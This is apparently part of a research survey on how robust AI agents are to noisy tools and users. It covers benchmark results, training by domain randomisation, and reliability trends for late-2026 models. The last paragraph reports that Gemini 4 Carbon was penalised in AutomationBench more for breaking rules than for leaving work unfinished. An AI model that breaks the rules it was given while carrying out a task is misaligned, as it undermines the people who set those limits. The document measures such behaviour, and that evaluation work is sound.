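Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise, which is true on τ²-bench, but the two did almost equal harm on VitaBench. An agent can often guess what a confusing customer means, but it can't guess the contents of a booking record. Failed calls were the most harmful tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful user noise. Noise in the middle of a task did more damage than noise at the beginning or end.

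Models that score higher on τ²-bench without tool noise usually score higher with it too (correlation 0.92), so a developer who picks a model by its score without noise will usually get one of the better models under noise. Stronger models also tended to keep a larger share of their score (correlation 0.53). However, a model's score without noise hardly predicts how many points it will lose (correlation 0.25). In one unusual case, Qwen3-Max with reasoning fell from 87 to 56 per cent, while o3 fell from 70 to 57 and finished slightly ahead.

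According to Wang and colleagues, reasoning models are less robust in most scenarios because they treat bad data as meaningful and build elaborate explanations around it. In their own τ²-bench tests with tool noise, however, six of the eight models they ran both with and without reasoning kept a larger share of their score with reasoning.

### Which disturbances hurt most, and whether training helps

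AgentRobustBench, which alters clean requests one way at a time, covers smaller models. Zhou and colleagues tested 21, all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters except OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public. They used 22 disturbances in four groups:

| What changed | Example | Typical loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or tool descriptions | A typing error | Under 5 |
| Set of available tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 |
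| Result of the first call | A time-out | About 30 |
| Information for choosing between similar tools | A wrong tool with "Fast" in its name | About 40 |

In the last group, models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency, even when its description listed a higher cost. Zhou and colleagues found a large loss after a failed call, while most models in the Princeton results coped well with faults. This difference may arise because Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time and graded the model's very next move.

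Larger models were better on clean requests but not reliably better on disturbed ones. On clean requests, LoopTool, a family of models trained for tool use, scored 71 per cent at 8 billion parameters and 78 per cent at 32 billion. After a failed first call, the larger version solved 38 per cent of tasks and the smaller one 42 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues then tried a training method from robotics called domain randomisation, in which a system practises under many varied conditions so that real ones seem less unfamiliar. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 16 of the disturbances and left out all six kinds of failed call. A model with the same starting point and training method, but clean training data, served as the comparison:

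| Condition | Clean training (% solved) | Varied training (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean requests | 64 | 64 |
| Misleading tool information | 19 | 31 |
| Failed first call, absent from training | 32 | 41 |

The gain on failed calls shows that some of the training carried over to a problem it had not covered. After training, the model stopped without making another call about 240 times instead of 380, although it also made slightly more wrong calls.

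The results of a second experiment were more modest. The researchers left out misleading tool information and trained only on changes to wording and to the set of tools. Success with misleading information rose from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent when a training set of the same size included such information, so about a third of the benefit carried over. All the tasks were single requests, and the researchers haven't tested the method on larger models.

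How a model learns may matter as much as the data it learns from. Another 3-billion-parameter model, trained by imitating correct calls rather than by reinforcement learning, solved 60 per cent of clean tasks but only about 2 per cent of tasks after a failed call.

### The models of autumn 2026

In late November 2026, the newest models on Princeton's dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton has paused adding new models to *HAL*, its wider leaderboard for agents. No one has yet published the full set of reliability measurements for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

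Even so, part of the February conclusion is now out of date. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan then called predictability the weakest dimension across models. In newer results for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistency is as weak as predictability or weaker. The claim that reliability has barely changed also no longer holds on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 reaches 0.89.

Stronger models are still not necessarily more reliable on open-ended work. Princeton researchers report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although both are more accurate.

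A newer model can also do worse on particular tasks. In July 2026, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter ... Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on the same private tasks at matching reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 passed fewer of them and was less reliable over repeated attempts. Toloka ran the two models at different times, so changes in OpenAI's service could explain part of the difference.

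For the latest models, the closest evidence comes from tests that measure both completed work and broken rules. In one of these, Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Carbon lost more points for breaking rules than for leaving work unfinished.
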